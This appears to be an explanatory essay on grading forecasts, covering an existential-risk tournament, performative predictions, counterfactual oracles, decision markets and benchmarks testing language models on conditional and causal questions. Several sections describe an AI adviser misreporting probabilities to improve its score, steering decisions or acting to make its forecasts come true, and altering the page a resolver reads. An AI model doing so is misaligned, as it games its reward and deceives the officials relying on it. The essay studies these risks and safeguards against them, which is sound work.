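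### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most ambitious attempt to connect gradable questions with ungradable ones. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, with dozens of shorter-run questions as well. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in these risks and others were superforecasters.

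The organisers wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had moved the other much.

The organisers also hoped to use accuracy on the short-run questions to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. The institute published a first check in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, when 38 of the 172 questions had settled. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat a simple rule of predicting no change. One reason is that many questions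 were about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule is hard to beat on such questions, and its success is little evidence of whether the risks were real. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasters and may have beaten the rule.

Participants' accuracy on 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. Skill at short-run forecasting may be irrelevant to judging long-run risk. But so few questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill, and the noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The participants may also have been too similar in skill for a correlation to show.

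The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had put the probability at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%, so the result favours the specialists by nearly 4 to 1. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50.

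The Olympiad result should perhaps make us trust the specialists a little more on AI risk if the superforecasters thought AI was safe because they expected it to improve slowly. If they expected even very capable AI to remain under control, the result has no bearing on that belief. The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030.

### Whether to forecast at all

There is a strong case that nobody can grade these forecasts. For any single catastrophe, a lifetime of outcomes won't be enough to tell whether 1% or 0.1% was the better forecast. Every substitute depends on an assumption that the record can't test either, such as that the precursors lead to the catastrophe or that the simulator resembles the world. If one person puts the chance of human extinction this century at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, the same uneventful history will most likely be consistent with both forecasts.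 Without a penalty for being wrong, people may also choose numbers for effect. *Improving judgments of existential risk* predicts that those who see a threat as imminent will be the most inclined to overstate it and to insist that their forecasts are sincere.

The case for making the forecasts anyway is that governments have to divide their money between threats, and any division implies a view of how likely each one is. Tetlock and the writer Nassim Taleb tried to work out their differences on this in 2013, in a joint paper they never finished. Taleb's alternative was "anti-fragility", which broadly means building institutions that can take shocks, whatever they turn out to be. Tetlock objected that protecting institutions against every extreme risk is extremely expensive, so somebody has to set priorities, and that requires probabilities.

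Tetlock and his co-authors expect the most useful people to be those who update quickly over one to five years, early enough for a government to change course. They don't claim that anyone can see decades ahead, and their much more modest claim can be checked against outcomes.

A sensible way for the agency to use an ungraded probability is to check how much its decision depends on it. If a vaccine reserve is worth buying at 0.1% as well as at 1%, the two advisers' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it is worth buying only at 1%, the agency can't collect a record in time to settle the disagreement, so its officials will have to examine the advisers' reasons.

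## When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecaster gives a 90% chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. Readers who bank there see the forecast and withdraw their money, which helps cause a bank run. Suppose also that the measles adviser gives a 90% chance of at least 500 cases in one state by spring. In response, the state opens vaccination clinics in its schools, and only 80 people catch measles. The first forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 and the second a terrible 0.81, although the second did far more good.

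Both forecasts are performative, meaning that publishing or using them changes the chance of the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces the term "performative prediction" to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Hudson's examples include inflation forecasts, which affect what people buy and therefore inflation itself, and crime forecasts, which affect where the police go.

### Forecasts that remain true once published

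An honest performative forecast, meaning one that can affect the outcome it predicts, has to be right after people have reacted to it. A forecast is self-consistent if announcing a probability of p makes the event's probability p.

There may be several such reports. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, an announced probability of p gives a bank run a true probability of

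p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. A newspaper could truthfully announce any of these, but its readers would much prefer 10%.

There may also be no self-consistent report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. Every forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because no outbreak follows, and every forecast of 50% or lower is wrong because one does. This happens because the officials' response changes suddenly at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that at least one self-consistent report exists whenever the true probability changes smoothly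 with the forecast. For example, if officials increased distancing gradually with the forecast p, so that the chance of an outbreak was 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 50% would be right.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a self-consistent forecaster, meaning one calibrated to the effects of its own forecasts, can still have the worst expected loss available. The simplest case is an event that happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Announcing 50% is honest, but the expected Brier score is then 0.25, which is worse than for any other announcement.

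### Why a proper score no longer rewards honesty

Take another bank, where a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent report is 40%, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24. For any report p, the expected score is

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster's best report is 0%, which has an expected score of 0.20. After that report, the run has a 20% chance of happening, even though the forecaster has told depositors that it can't happen.

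In the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty, the event's probability q was fixed, so the forecaster could change only the misreporting part of the expected score, (p − q)², and not the rest, q(1 − q). Here the forecast also changes q, so it affects both parts. Moving the forecast from 40% to 0% raises the first part from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the second from 0.24 to 0.16, because a run with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance.

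The log score has the same flaw, though a report of 0% never scores best for something that might happen. The best-scoring report is about 18%, when the true chance is 29%.

In the bank with three self-consistent reports, the incentive is worse:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
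| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who cared only about its score would announce that a run was certain, and would very nearly cause one.

This can happen without any forecaster planning it. In the 0.2 + 0.5p example, an adviser that habitually forecasts 0% beats an honest one by 0.04, several times the usual gap between top forecasters. An agency that tries many advisers on questions like this and keeps the best scorer will tend to keep one that misreports. Hudson lists this kind of selection among the ways the problem could arise. Another is that a model trained only on historical data, where its forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes, might behave differently once it has information that they can.

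### How far the best report can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues prove limits on the damage. Suppose the true chance changes smoothly with the forecast, by at most L percentage points for each point of forecast. Under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report p and the chance it produces is at most L × |p − 0.5|. If L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent report, and p lies within L × |p − 0.5|/(1 − L) of it. The largest possible gaps, in percentage points, are:

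| Influence (L) | Between the report and the true chance | Between the report and the self-consistent one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |

These are worst cases, but Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that they do occur for influence up to 0.5. They also simulated 948 random problems with five possible outcomes each. The average error was 0.10, about the same as getting two of the five probabilities wrong by seven percentage points each.

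For a yes-or-no question, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the agency knows an upper limit on L, but the stakes must grow exponentially across the probability scale. With L at 0.5 and a permitted error of five points, the exponential rule penalizes the same small misreport nearly 3,000 times as heavily near 90% as near 10%, so a forecaster would have almost no reason to be careful about low probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. When the influence is small, the best achievable error grows at least in proportion to L.

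A forecaster can reach self-consistent reports without ever taking its own influence into account. Suppose it starts at 0% in the 0.2 + 0.5p example, sees runs at 20% of such banks, and forecasts 20% next time. The frequency rises to 30%, then 35%, and the forecasts settle at 40%. Perdomo and colleagues studied repeated retraining of this kind. The process needs many similar events, and the starting point can determine where the forecasts settle. At the bank with three self-consistent reports, a forecaster that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%.

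### Scoring forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual Oracle". An oracle here means an AI that can only answer questions. The proposal was meant for systems clever enough to manipulate their readers, and it works like this:

1. The AI gives its forecast.
2. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores it.
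3. Otherwise the AI gets a score of zero whatever happens, and only then do people read the forecast.

The AI can be rewarded only when nobody reads its forecast, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers. Its best strategy is to report how likely the event would be if nobody saw the forecast.

The oracle predicts how likely an event is if nobody sees the forecast, which can differ from how likely it is once people do. For example, if a bank has a 30% chance of a run when no forecast is published, the oracle forecasts 30%, but publishing that number might raise the chance to 35%. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts partly fulfilled themselves. A company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published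 ones.

When officials ask for a warning, they usually want to know what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks ought to be self-defeating. An adviser that forecasts a 70% risk if nobody hears the warning gives the state a reason to open clinics, and the agency doesn't mark the adviser down when the clinics work.

By hiding some forecasts, the agency will sometimes miss a warning it needed. It also learns slowly. If it settles 50 questions a year and hides one forecast in ten, it can score only five a year, and telling apart two advisers whose Brier scores differ by 0.01 could take more than 150 years. When it hides one AI's forecast, it also cannot ask a second AI the same question, because the first might then be forecasting what happens when people read the second's answer.

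### Fewer readers

A simpler precaution is to show the forecast to fewer people. Suppose restricting it to a few regulators cuts its influence from 0.5 to 0.1, while the self-consistent report stays at 40%. The chance of a run is then 0.36 + 0.1p. The best-scoring report is 38.75%, which makes the true chance 39.9%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about one.

But depositors might have wanted to know, and outsiders can't check a secret record. Restricting the audience also fails when the few readers have the power to act. A confidential measles forecast that only the state health department sees can still lead to vaccination clinics that change the outcome.

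Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits what the AI may say, for example to a choice from a short list of safe answers. This helps against long, persuasive messages, but a single "yes" may still start a bank run. They warn against using this design where giving an answer can itself make an unlikely event likely.

Boeken and colleagues mention that Covid forecasters sometimes forecast only a short time ahead, so that new public health measures would have little time to alter the outcome. This works, but it excludes the longer forecasts that officials need for planning.

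### A forecast for each response

The adviser can give a separate forecast for each action the officials might take. In the Covid example, it would forecast 0% with social distancing and 100% without, and both forecasts would be right whichever the officials chose. Climate scientists do much the same when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this fully solves the problem of finding a correct forecast only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome except through the listed responses. A measles forecast that frightens parents into vaccinating would break this condition, unless the parents' reaction were on the list. The responses also need enough detail, because if "open clinics" doesn't specify the schools, the forecast may influence which ones are chosen.

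Even when correct forecasts exist, the adviser may score better by lying. Suppose school clinics have a 50% chance of ending an outbreak within a month, reminder letters have a 25% chance, and the agency will choose whichever the adviser rates higher. If the adviser is honest, the agency opens clinics and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for clinics and 25% for letters, the agency sends letters and the adviser's expected score improves to 0.19. The lie doesn't show in its record, because nobody finds out how the clinics would have done. Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from earlier work and proved that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent such problems in general.

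They propose two solutions. The first is for the agency to reward the adviser mainly for good outcomes, with a bonus for accuracy too small for the adviser to gain by recommending a worse response. This requires the agency to put a number on every outcome, which is hard when it is weighing lives against money.

Or it can score only the misreporting part, (p − q)², so that the adviser gains nothing by making events easier to predict. Nobody knows q, but the agency can estimate this part without bias if n similar cases received the same forecast and the same response:

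(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where r is the share of cases in which the event happened. If the adviser forecast 30% for each of 20 districts and 8 had outbreaks, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.0126, or about −0.003. A negative error is impossible, so the estimate is mostly noise, but on average it rewards honesty. This could work for district outbreaks. It can't work for a national epidemic or the collapse of a particular bank, which supply one outcome each.

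### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and score each on how much it beats the others. If all are scored on the same event, the q(1 − q) part of the score is the same for each and cancels, so none gains by making the event easier to predict.

In the example with clinics and letters, suppose a second adviser honestly says 50% for clinics, and the agency believes the more hopeful forecast for each response. The agency opens clinics, and the adviser who said 20% gets a worse expected Brier score, 0.34 against the rival's 0.25. If both had said 20%, either could have gained 0.09 by switching to the honest 50%. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no adviser can do better by changing only its own forecasts, the agency takes the response it would prefer if it knew the truth. Any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike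 and all forecasters alike must be zero-sum, meaning one forecaster's gain equals the others' loss.

The proof's main weakness is its assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose both advisers know that clinics have a 50% chance, but only the first knows that letters have a 25% chance, while the second believes 45%. The agency averages their forecasts. If both are honest, it opens clinics and they score equally. If the first says 10% for clinics, the average for clinics falls to 30%, below the 35% for letters. The agency then sends letters, and the first adviser wins by 0.04 in expected score because its rival is wrong about letters. Competition has therefore given the first adviser a reason to steer the agency towards the option its rival understands least.

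Forecasts for responses that the agency doesn't choose also go unscored, so advisers have little reason to get them exactly right. Hudson shows that choosing at random among acceptable responses would fix this, but the agency would sometimes take one that isn't the best.

Hudson tested the method by training small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards and less accurate overall. With competition, accuracy rose across all actions and the decision-maker got better results. Models that had already learned to steer also stopped doing so when competition was added. Nobody has shown that these results hold for large models and real decisions.

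### Influence that doesn't depend on the message

An AI that can act as well as forecast can help make its own forecasts come true. Harford quotes the author Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow "is to make them be there". Suppose the adviser also runs the system that sends vaccination reminders to parents, and it has forecast that coverage in one district will stay below 85%. It could make that forecast more likely to come true by sending fewer reminders.

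Hiding the forecast doesn't help here, because the adviser can affect the outcome without anyone reading it. Hudson notes that a purely predictive model is safer in this respect, since by default it can only predict. The agency could use separate systems for forecasting and acting, but it would lose the convenience of an all-in-one assistant. Alternatively, it could refuse to score an adviser on events it can affect, but the adviser's record would then omit the events where its actions matter most.

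An AI could also interfere with the record rather than with measles itself, for instance by altering the page that the resolver reads. Neither competition nor hidden forecasts would prevent this, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's design works only if nobody can manipulate its automatic scoring.

### Experiments with language models

There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests whether a language model will misreport a probability to make an event easier to predict, though several from 2026 come close.

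*Machine Spirits* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models deliberately steer outcomes toward their forecasts. In it, six language models forecast prices in an artificial market for 50 rounds and earn money for accuracy. Their forecasts of the next price determine the current price, which is used to score their previous forecasts. A model could therefore try to improve the score of its last forecast by choosing a new one that moves the current price toward it. But each model makes only one of the six forecasts, and the experiment was designed to study speculation, so a price bubble would be poor evidence of deliberate steering.

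In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) told three models about George Soros's theory that investors' beliefs change the companies they are trying to value. The models then forecast the direction of the US stock market each month through the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. With five years of price history, the fullest explanation of the theory raised GPT-5's accuracy from 53% to 59% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 56% to 53%. Each test covered 144 months, so changes of this size could easily be luck. The data were also historical, so the models' forecasts couldn't affect the market.

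In another experiment, predictions falsely attributed to an AI affected what people chose. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a box holding $1 and a second box holding either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second, which held $3 if the "AI" had predicted that they would take only that one. In one of the studies, 201 people played five rounds. The supposed AI made the same prediction every time, "both" for some people and "only the second" for others, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

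Most of the rise in accuracy came from people whose second box was always empty. They learned to take both boxes, which was sensible, so the AI's prediction that they would take both came true more often. From the record alone, the AI would have appeared to be getting better at predicting people.

A direct test on language models would be inexpensive. Researchers could tell a model that its forecast of p makes an event's chance 0.2 + 0.5p, explain the Brier score, and see whether it forecasts 40% or 0%. An answer of 0% might only mean that the model had done the algebra the prompt seemed to call for. A more informative test would leave out the formula, train the model on its scores over many rounds, and track which answer it moves towards.

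## Comparing a plan with what was not done

Suppose the agency runs its measles campaign in a school district, and the district has no outbreak in the next year. The campaign may have prevented one, or there may not have been one even without the campaign. A plan is good or bad only in comparison with the alternatives, and once the agency carries out the plan, it can't observe how the alternatives would have gone.

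The agency could ask its adviser for either of two forecasts:

- A conditional forecast is the chance that a district avoids an outbreak, given that it turns out to have had a campaign. In symbols, this is P(Y | A), where Y is avoiding an outbreak and A is having a campaign.
- A causal forecast is the chance that a district would avoid an outbreak if the agency ran a campaign there, whatever reasons usually lead to campaigns. This is P(Y | do(A)).

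Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues. A voter can't conclude from this that the Democrats would harm the economy.

### A campaign that looks harmful

Suppose there are 2,000 districts, half of them at high risk. In high-risk districts, the campaign raises the chance of avoiding an outbreak from 40% to 60%. In the others, it raises the chance from 85% to 90%. The agency sensibly concentrates on the places that need help, so it runs the campaign in 90% of high-risk districts and 10% of the rest. If outcomes exactly match the probabilities, these are the districts that avoid an outbreak:

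| | High-risk | Lower-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a campaign | 540 of 900 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) |
| Without a campaign | 40 of 100 (40%) | 765 of 900 (85%) | 805 of 1,000 (80.5%) |

Districts with a campaign do 17.5 percentage points worse, although the campaign helps both kinds of district. It helps one kind by 20 points and the other by 5, so its true average benefit is 12.5 points. If the campaign ran everywhere, 75% of districts would be protected, compared with 62.5% if it ran nowhere.

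Ordinary scoring makes matters worse because it can favor conditional forecasts over causal ones. Suppose two advisers know which districts had a campaign but not which were high-risk. One gives the conditional forecasts, 63% with a campaign and 80.5% without. The other gives the causal forecasts, 75% with a campaign and 62.5% without. The second adviser's average Brier score is worse by about 0.023, which is more than the usual gap between top forecasters. If an agency kept the adviser with the better score, it would be relying on forecasts that make scrapping the campaign look like the better choice.

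The problem disappears if the agency asks about each kind of district separately, because the conditional and causal forecasts are then the same. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that one could build causal forecasts by asking for conditional forecasts under every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method depends on the list including every relevant circumstance. If officials also favoured districts where worried doctors had phoned them, and nobody recorded the calls, asking about more combinations of the other circumstances wouldn't correct for that.

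### Weighting by the chance of being chosen

Another way to recover the truth uses the chance that each district had of getting what it got:

1. For each district, find the probability of the treatment it received. A high-risk district had a 90% chance of a campaign and a 10% chance of none.
2. Count each district as one divided by that probability. A lower-risk district with a campaign counts as ten districts, because it has to stand in for nine others like it that went without.
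3. Add up the weighted successes under each treatment and divide by the total number of districts.

With the campaign, the weighted successes are 540/0.9 + 90/0.1 = 1,500, which is 75% of 2,000. Without it, they are 40/0.1 + 765/0.9 = 1,250, or 62.5%. The difference is 12.5 points, which is the correct value.

This works only if the probabilities are right. An agency that believed they were 80% and 20%, instead of the true 90% and 10%, would get 56.3% with the campaign and 57.8% without, and conclude that the campaign did slight harm. One sign of the error would be that the campaign districts' weights add up to 1,625 instead of 2,000. But weights can add up correctly and still be wrong. If the agency assumed that every district had a 50% chance, the weights would add up to exactly 2,000, and it would again be comparing 63% with 80.5%.

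Very small probabilities make the estimate noisy. If only 1% of the 1,000 lower-risk districts get a campaign, those ten represent all 1,000, and one extra outbreak among them lowers the estimate for the whole group by ten points. The method fails when the probability is zero. If every high-risk district gets a campaign, there are no high-risk districts without one to count more heavily, and the agency can only guess how these districts would have done without a campaign.

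### Paying for forecasts about each option

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which are prediction markets on the results of each option. If a company is choosing between solar and wind power, traders in one market bet on whether solar would make a profit, and traders in a second market bet on whether wind would. The company picks the option with the better price. Bets on that option pay out according to what happens, and everyone who bet on the other gets a refund.

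Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* how this rewards lying. Suppose the markets give solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really one-third and agrees with the wind forecast. If the trader honestly corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind. The solar bets are then void, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. The trader can instead correct the solar price and also claim that wind has no chance. The company then builds solar, with a one-third chance of a profit, instead of wind, with a 40% chance, and the trader expects a reward for improving the solar forecast.

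Othman and Sandholm first noticed this in 2010, for a single expert. They also showed that no payment rule can guarantee honesty if the forecasts determine the choice with certainty. Two experts who disagree only about an option that nobody will try expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule can give both of them a reason to be truthful.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the score by the chance of the option taken. This is the same weighting as for the districts. If option a has probability R(a) and its forecast has an expected score S(a), the expected payment is

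Σ R(a) × S(a)/R(a) = Σ S(a),

as if the agency had tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to come up.

The adviser described earlier could improve its Brier score by giving school clinics a 20% chance of ending an outbreak when the true chance was 50%, because the agency then sent letters instead. Suppose the agency now takes the higher-rated option 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, and weights the scores. An honest adviser's expected score is 0.25 for clinics and 0.19 for letters, a total of 0.44. Lying raises the clinics part to 0.34 and the total to 0.53, whichever option the agency favours, so it now worsens the adviser's expected score.

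The drawback is that the agency sometimes sends letters when it knows clinics are better. A 10% chance of doing so lowers the success rate by 2.5 percentage points on average. A 1% chance lowers it by only a quarter of a point, but the adviser's score on letters is then multiplied by 100, so one unlucky outcome can outweigh years of good forecasts. And for some decisions, such as whether to go to war, no responsible government would accept even a 1% chance of deliberately taking the worse option.

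Chen and colleagues also show that a decision-maker can avoid randomness by asking one expert for a recommendation and rewarding them according to the result. This can produce good choices, but the decision-maker doesn't learn how likely each option was to succeed.

### The 2025 dispute over decision markets

Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. Voters would decide what they want, and the government would adopt the policies that market prices indicate are most likely to achieve it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight (2025) argues that these markets produce conditional forecasts rather than the causal ones that decisions need.

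Suppose Tesla's board is considering firing Elon Musk, and traders have heard that the chair may secretly want to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is more likely to be true, and she might also damage the company. Tesla's expected share price if Musk is fired could therefore be low even if a new chief executive would do better. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) makes the general point with an example in which the United States has a two-in-seven chance of a nuclear attack whichever candidate becomes president, yet the chance differs once we condition on who won.

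Even when prices make the decision automatically, so that nobody's motives affect it, they can favor the worse option. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin whose contract has the higher price is flipped, and that contract pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. Buyers of the other contract get their money back. Coin A is the better one to flip, but coin B's contract is the better one to buy. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they bid up its contract, which then pays a dollar. If they discover that B always lands tails, the contract's price collapses and the buyer gets a refund.

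Bolton Bailey then set up this market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, and promised to reveal coin B's true nature a day before the close. Coin B rose to 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Hanson accepts that prices like this are badly biased, but *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* argues that the bias arises only when traders set the price, new information then arrives, and somebody decides after that. Prices in Bailey's market were sound by the time it closed, after the reveal. Hanson proposes announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would open a new market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. *Decision Selection Bias* adds a worst-case example in which the bias makes a company keep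 a chief executive it should dismiss, then varies the assumptions to argue that such reversals are rare.

A commenter on Dynomight's post defended the markets differently. Suppose one option in a market on cancer treatments is to cut off the patient's left leg, and there is a 1% chance that later scans will show this to be the best choice. Buying that contract early is nearly free of risk, so its price will be too high. But if the price rose enough that the surgeon might really operate, anyone who thought it a bad idea would sell. On this view, the price of an unlikely option is unreliable, but the option with the highest price at the end may still be the right one. That fits what happened in Bailey's market, but it fits less well when the market might close on any day without warning, because coin B can be in the lead at that moment.

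*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would appear even without outside information. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market would approve it only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of good times and put a higher value on contracts that pay out after approval. That makes approval more likely, even though the bull is a waste. This could happen, but only if traders share a belief about what approval means, and they might equally take the bull as a sign of desperation.

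There is little real-world evidence on how well decision markets work. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features trading at low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied, possibly because traders assumed Ford would only test a feature with some merit. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers, so the results are hard to interpret. Manifold's traders used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against one opponent and won four games to three. A player choosing at random would win such a match about half the time.

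The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hanson concedes that information arriving at the wrong moment distorts prices, and Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them as sceptically as any other observational statistic. The remaining question is how often the conditions for an unbiased price hold. They probably don't hold often for a government agency, because its officials know things that traders don't and rarely decide at a time announced in advance. An AI adviser has an advantage here, because the agency can show it the confidential files just before deciding, which it could hardly do with a public market.

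Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market approves, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. The critic who gave the bronze bull example replies that a little randomness removes only a little of the bias. If a market approves the bull 90% of the time in a strong economy, deciding 5% of cases by coin flip lowers that to 88%. The critic is right if every bet pays out equally, but paying out only on bets decided by coin flip would remove the link to the economy.

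The critic objects that traders could manipulate that version. Suppose 1% of decisions are random, bets count only on those decisions, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor could bid up its own proposal and win the contract 79% of the time, while risking its money only 0.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues' weighting would multiply the stakes by 200, making the contractor's expected loss as large as in an ordinary market. Honest traders would then need enough money to cover the larger stakes too, so few might take part.

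### Tests in simulated worlds

Researchers can avoid this problem by using a simulator, where they can run the same world with and without an action. In 2017, an American intelligence research agency proposed scoring forecasters this way, using games of *Civilization*. Lee and colleagues have since tested 24 language models on both kinds of question in ForecastBench-Sim, their benchmark of replayed worlds.

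The conditional questions use FreeCiv. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and estimates the probability of an event, such as two civilizations agreeing to a ceasefire by turn 120. It then learns one true fact about the next thirty turns, such as that a third civilization gained four cities, and answers again. The correct second answer is the share of replays with that fact in which the event happened.

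Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount so often that, on average, they would have done about as well by ignoring the fact. Only 7 of the 24 improved overall. Forecasts worsened most when the fact was about the quantity being forecast, such as when a model was told that a civilization had lost three cities and asked how many it would have later.

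Most of the error existed before the models learned the fact. Their final forecasts had an average excess Brier score (the part due to missing the true probability) of 0.119. A forecaster who knew the event's true overall probability but ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. No model beat a baseline of past frequencies from other games, which scored 0.064. So the experiment is a fair test of updating, but to do well on it, a model would mainly need to understand FreeCiv better.

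The causal questions use Starsim, a disease simulator, with four regions of 5,000 people. The forecasting model receives data from the first 20 days of an epidemic. It is then told that 25%, 50% or 90% of people will be vaccinated on day 21, and that the vaccine cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. It forecasts new infections up to day 40 or day 60. One model skipped some questions, and the other 23 all beat a baseline that assumed the vaccine had no effect.

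That baseline is easy to beat, since anyone who expects a strong vaccine to prevent infections will beat it. The questions without a vaccine used a harder baseline, a textbook epidemic model that tracks how many people are susceptible, infectious and recovered. It used only figures printed in the report, and just 7 of 24 language models beat it. An agency with a question like this should probably run the textbook model first.

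Starsim also leaves out the selection that made the measles campaign look harmful. The researchers impose the vaccine on a region, but they don't pick the region because it is badly hit. A language model that always confused conditional with causal forecasts could therefore still score well. A harder test would be to show the model records from a world where officials sent vaccines to the worst-hit places, and then ask it what vaccination would do elsewhere.

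In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used FreeCiv's engine to test eleven language models on causal questions. They edited saved games, such as by changing a civilization's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and ran each game on with and without the edit. They also made placebo edits that should have had little or no relevant effect. Most of the models predicted the direction of the real effects better than chance. Nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 on predicting the size of the effects, where always predicting no effect would score 0 and perfect predictions would score 1. The models changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit as after a real one. If an official asked such a model what a minor policy would do, it might well predict a large effect when there is none.

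There is less evidence from real questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year ago, and that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts, as if they had not fully understood the idea. The experts Alexander spoke to expected steady rather than sudden improvement. They thought current systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new benchmark. An AI adviser's good record on ordinary questions is therefore only weak evidence that its forecasts of a policy's effects are accurate.

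### A decision that happens once

An agency usually can't replay its decisions or make them at random, but it can often stagger them. Suppose it can afford to run the campaign in 500 of the 2,000 districts in the first year and chooses them by lot. Each district then has a known 25% chance of going first, and the 1,500 still waiting show what happens without a campaign. If the true benefit is 12.5 points, the first year's estimate would normally fall between about 8 and 17. The real uncertainty would be larger because measles spreads between neighbouring districts, so their outcomes aren't independent.

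Officials who worry that a lottery neglects the children most at risk can give high-risk districts a 40% chance and the others 10%, which fills the same 500 places, and weight the results to account for the unequal chances. A staggered start can't measure the ten-year effect, because once every district has had the campaign, there are no districts without it left to compare.

When the whole country has to act at once, the agency can compare it with states or countries that did not run a campaign but had similar vaccination rates, outbreaks and health services. It should choose them before the results are in, and check that they had followed the same course as its own districts for several years before the campaign. This comparison is weaker than a lottery because the places that chose not to act may differ in ways nobody measured. One of them may also have started its own campaign after watching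 its neighbours.

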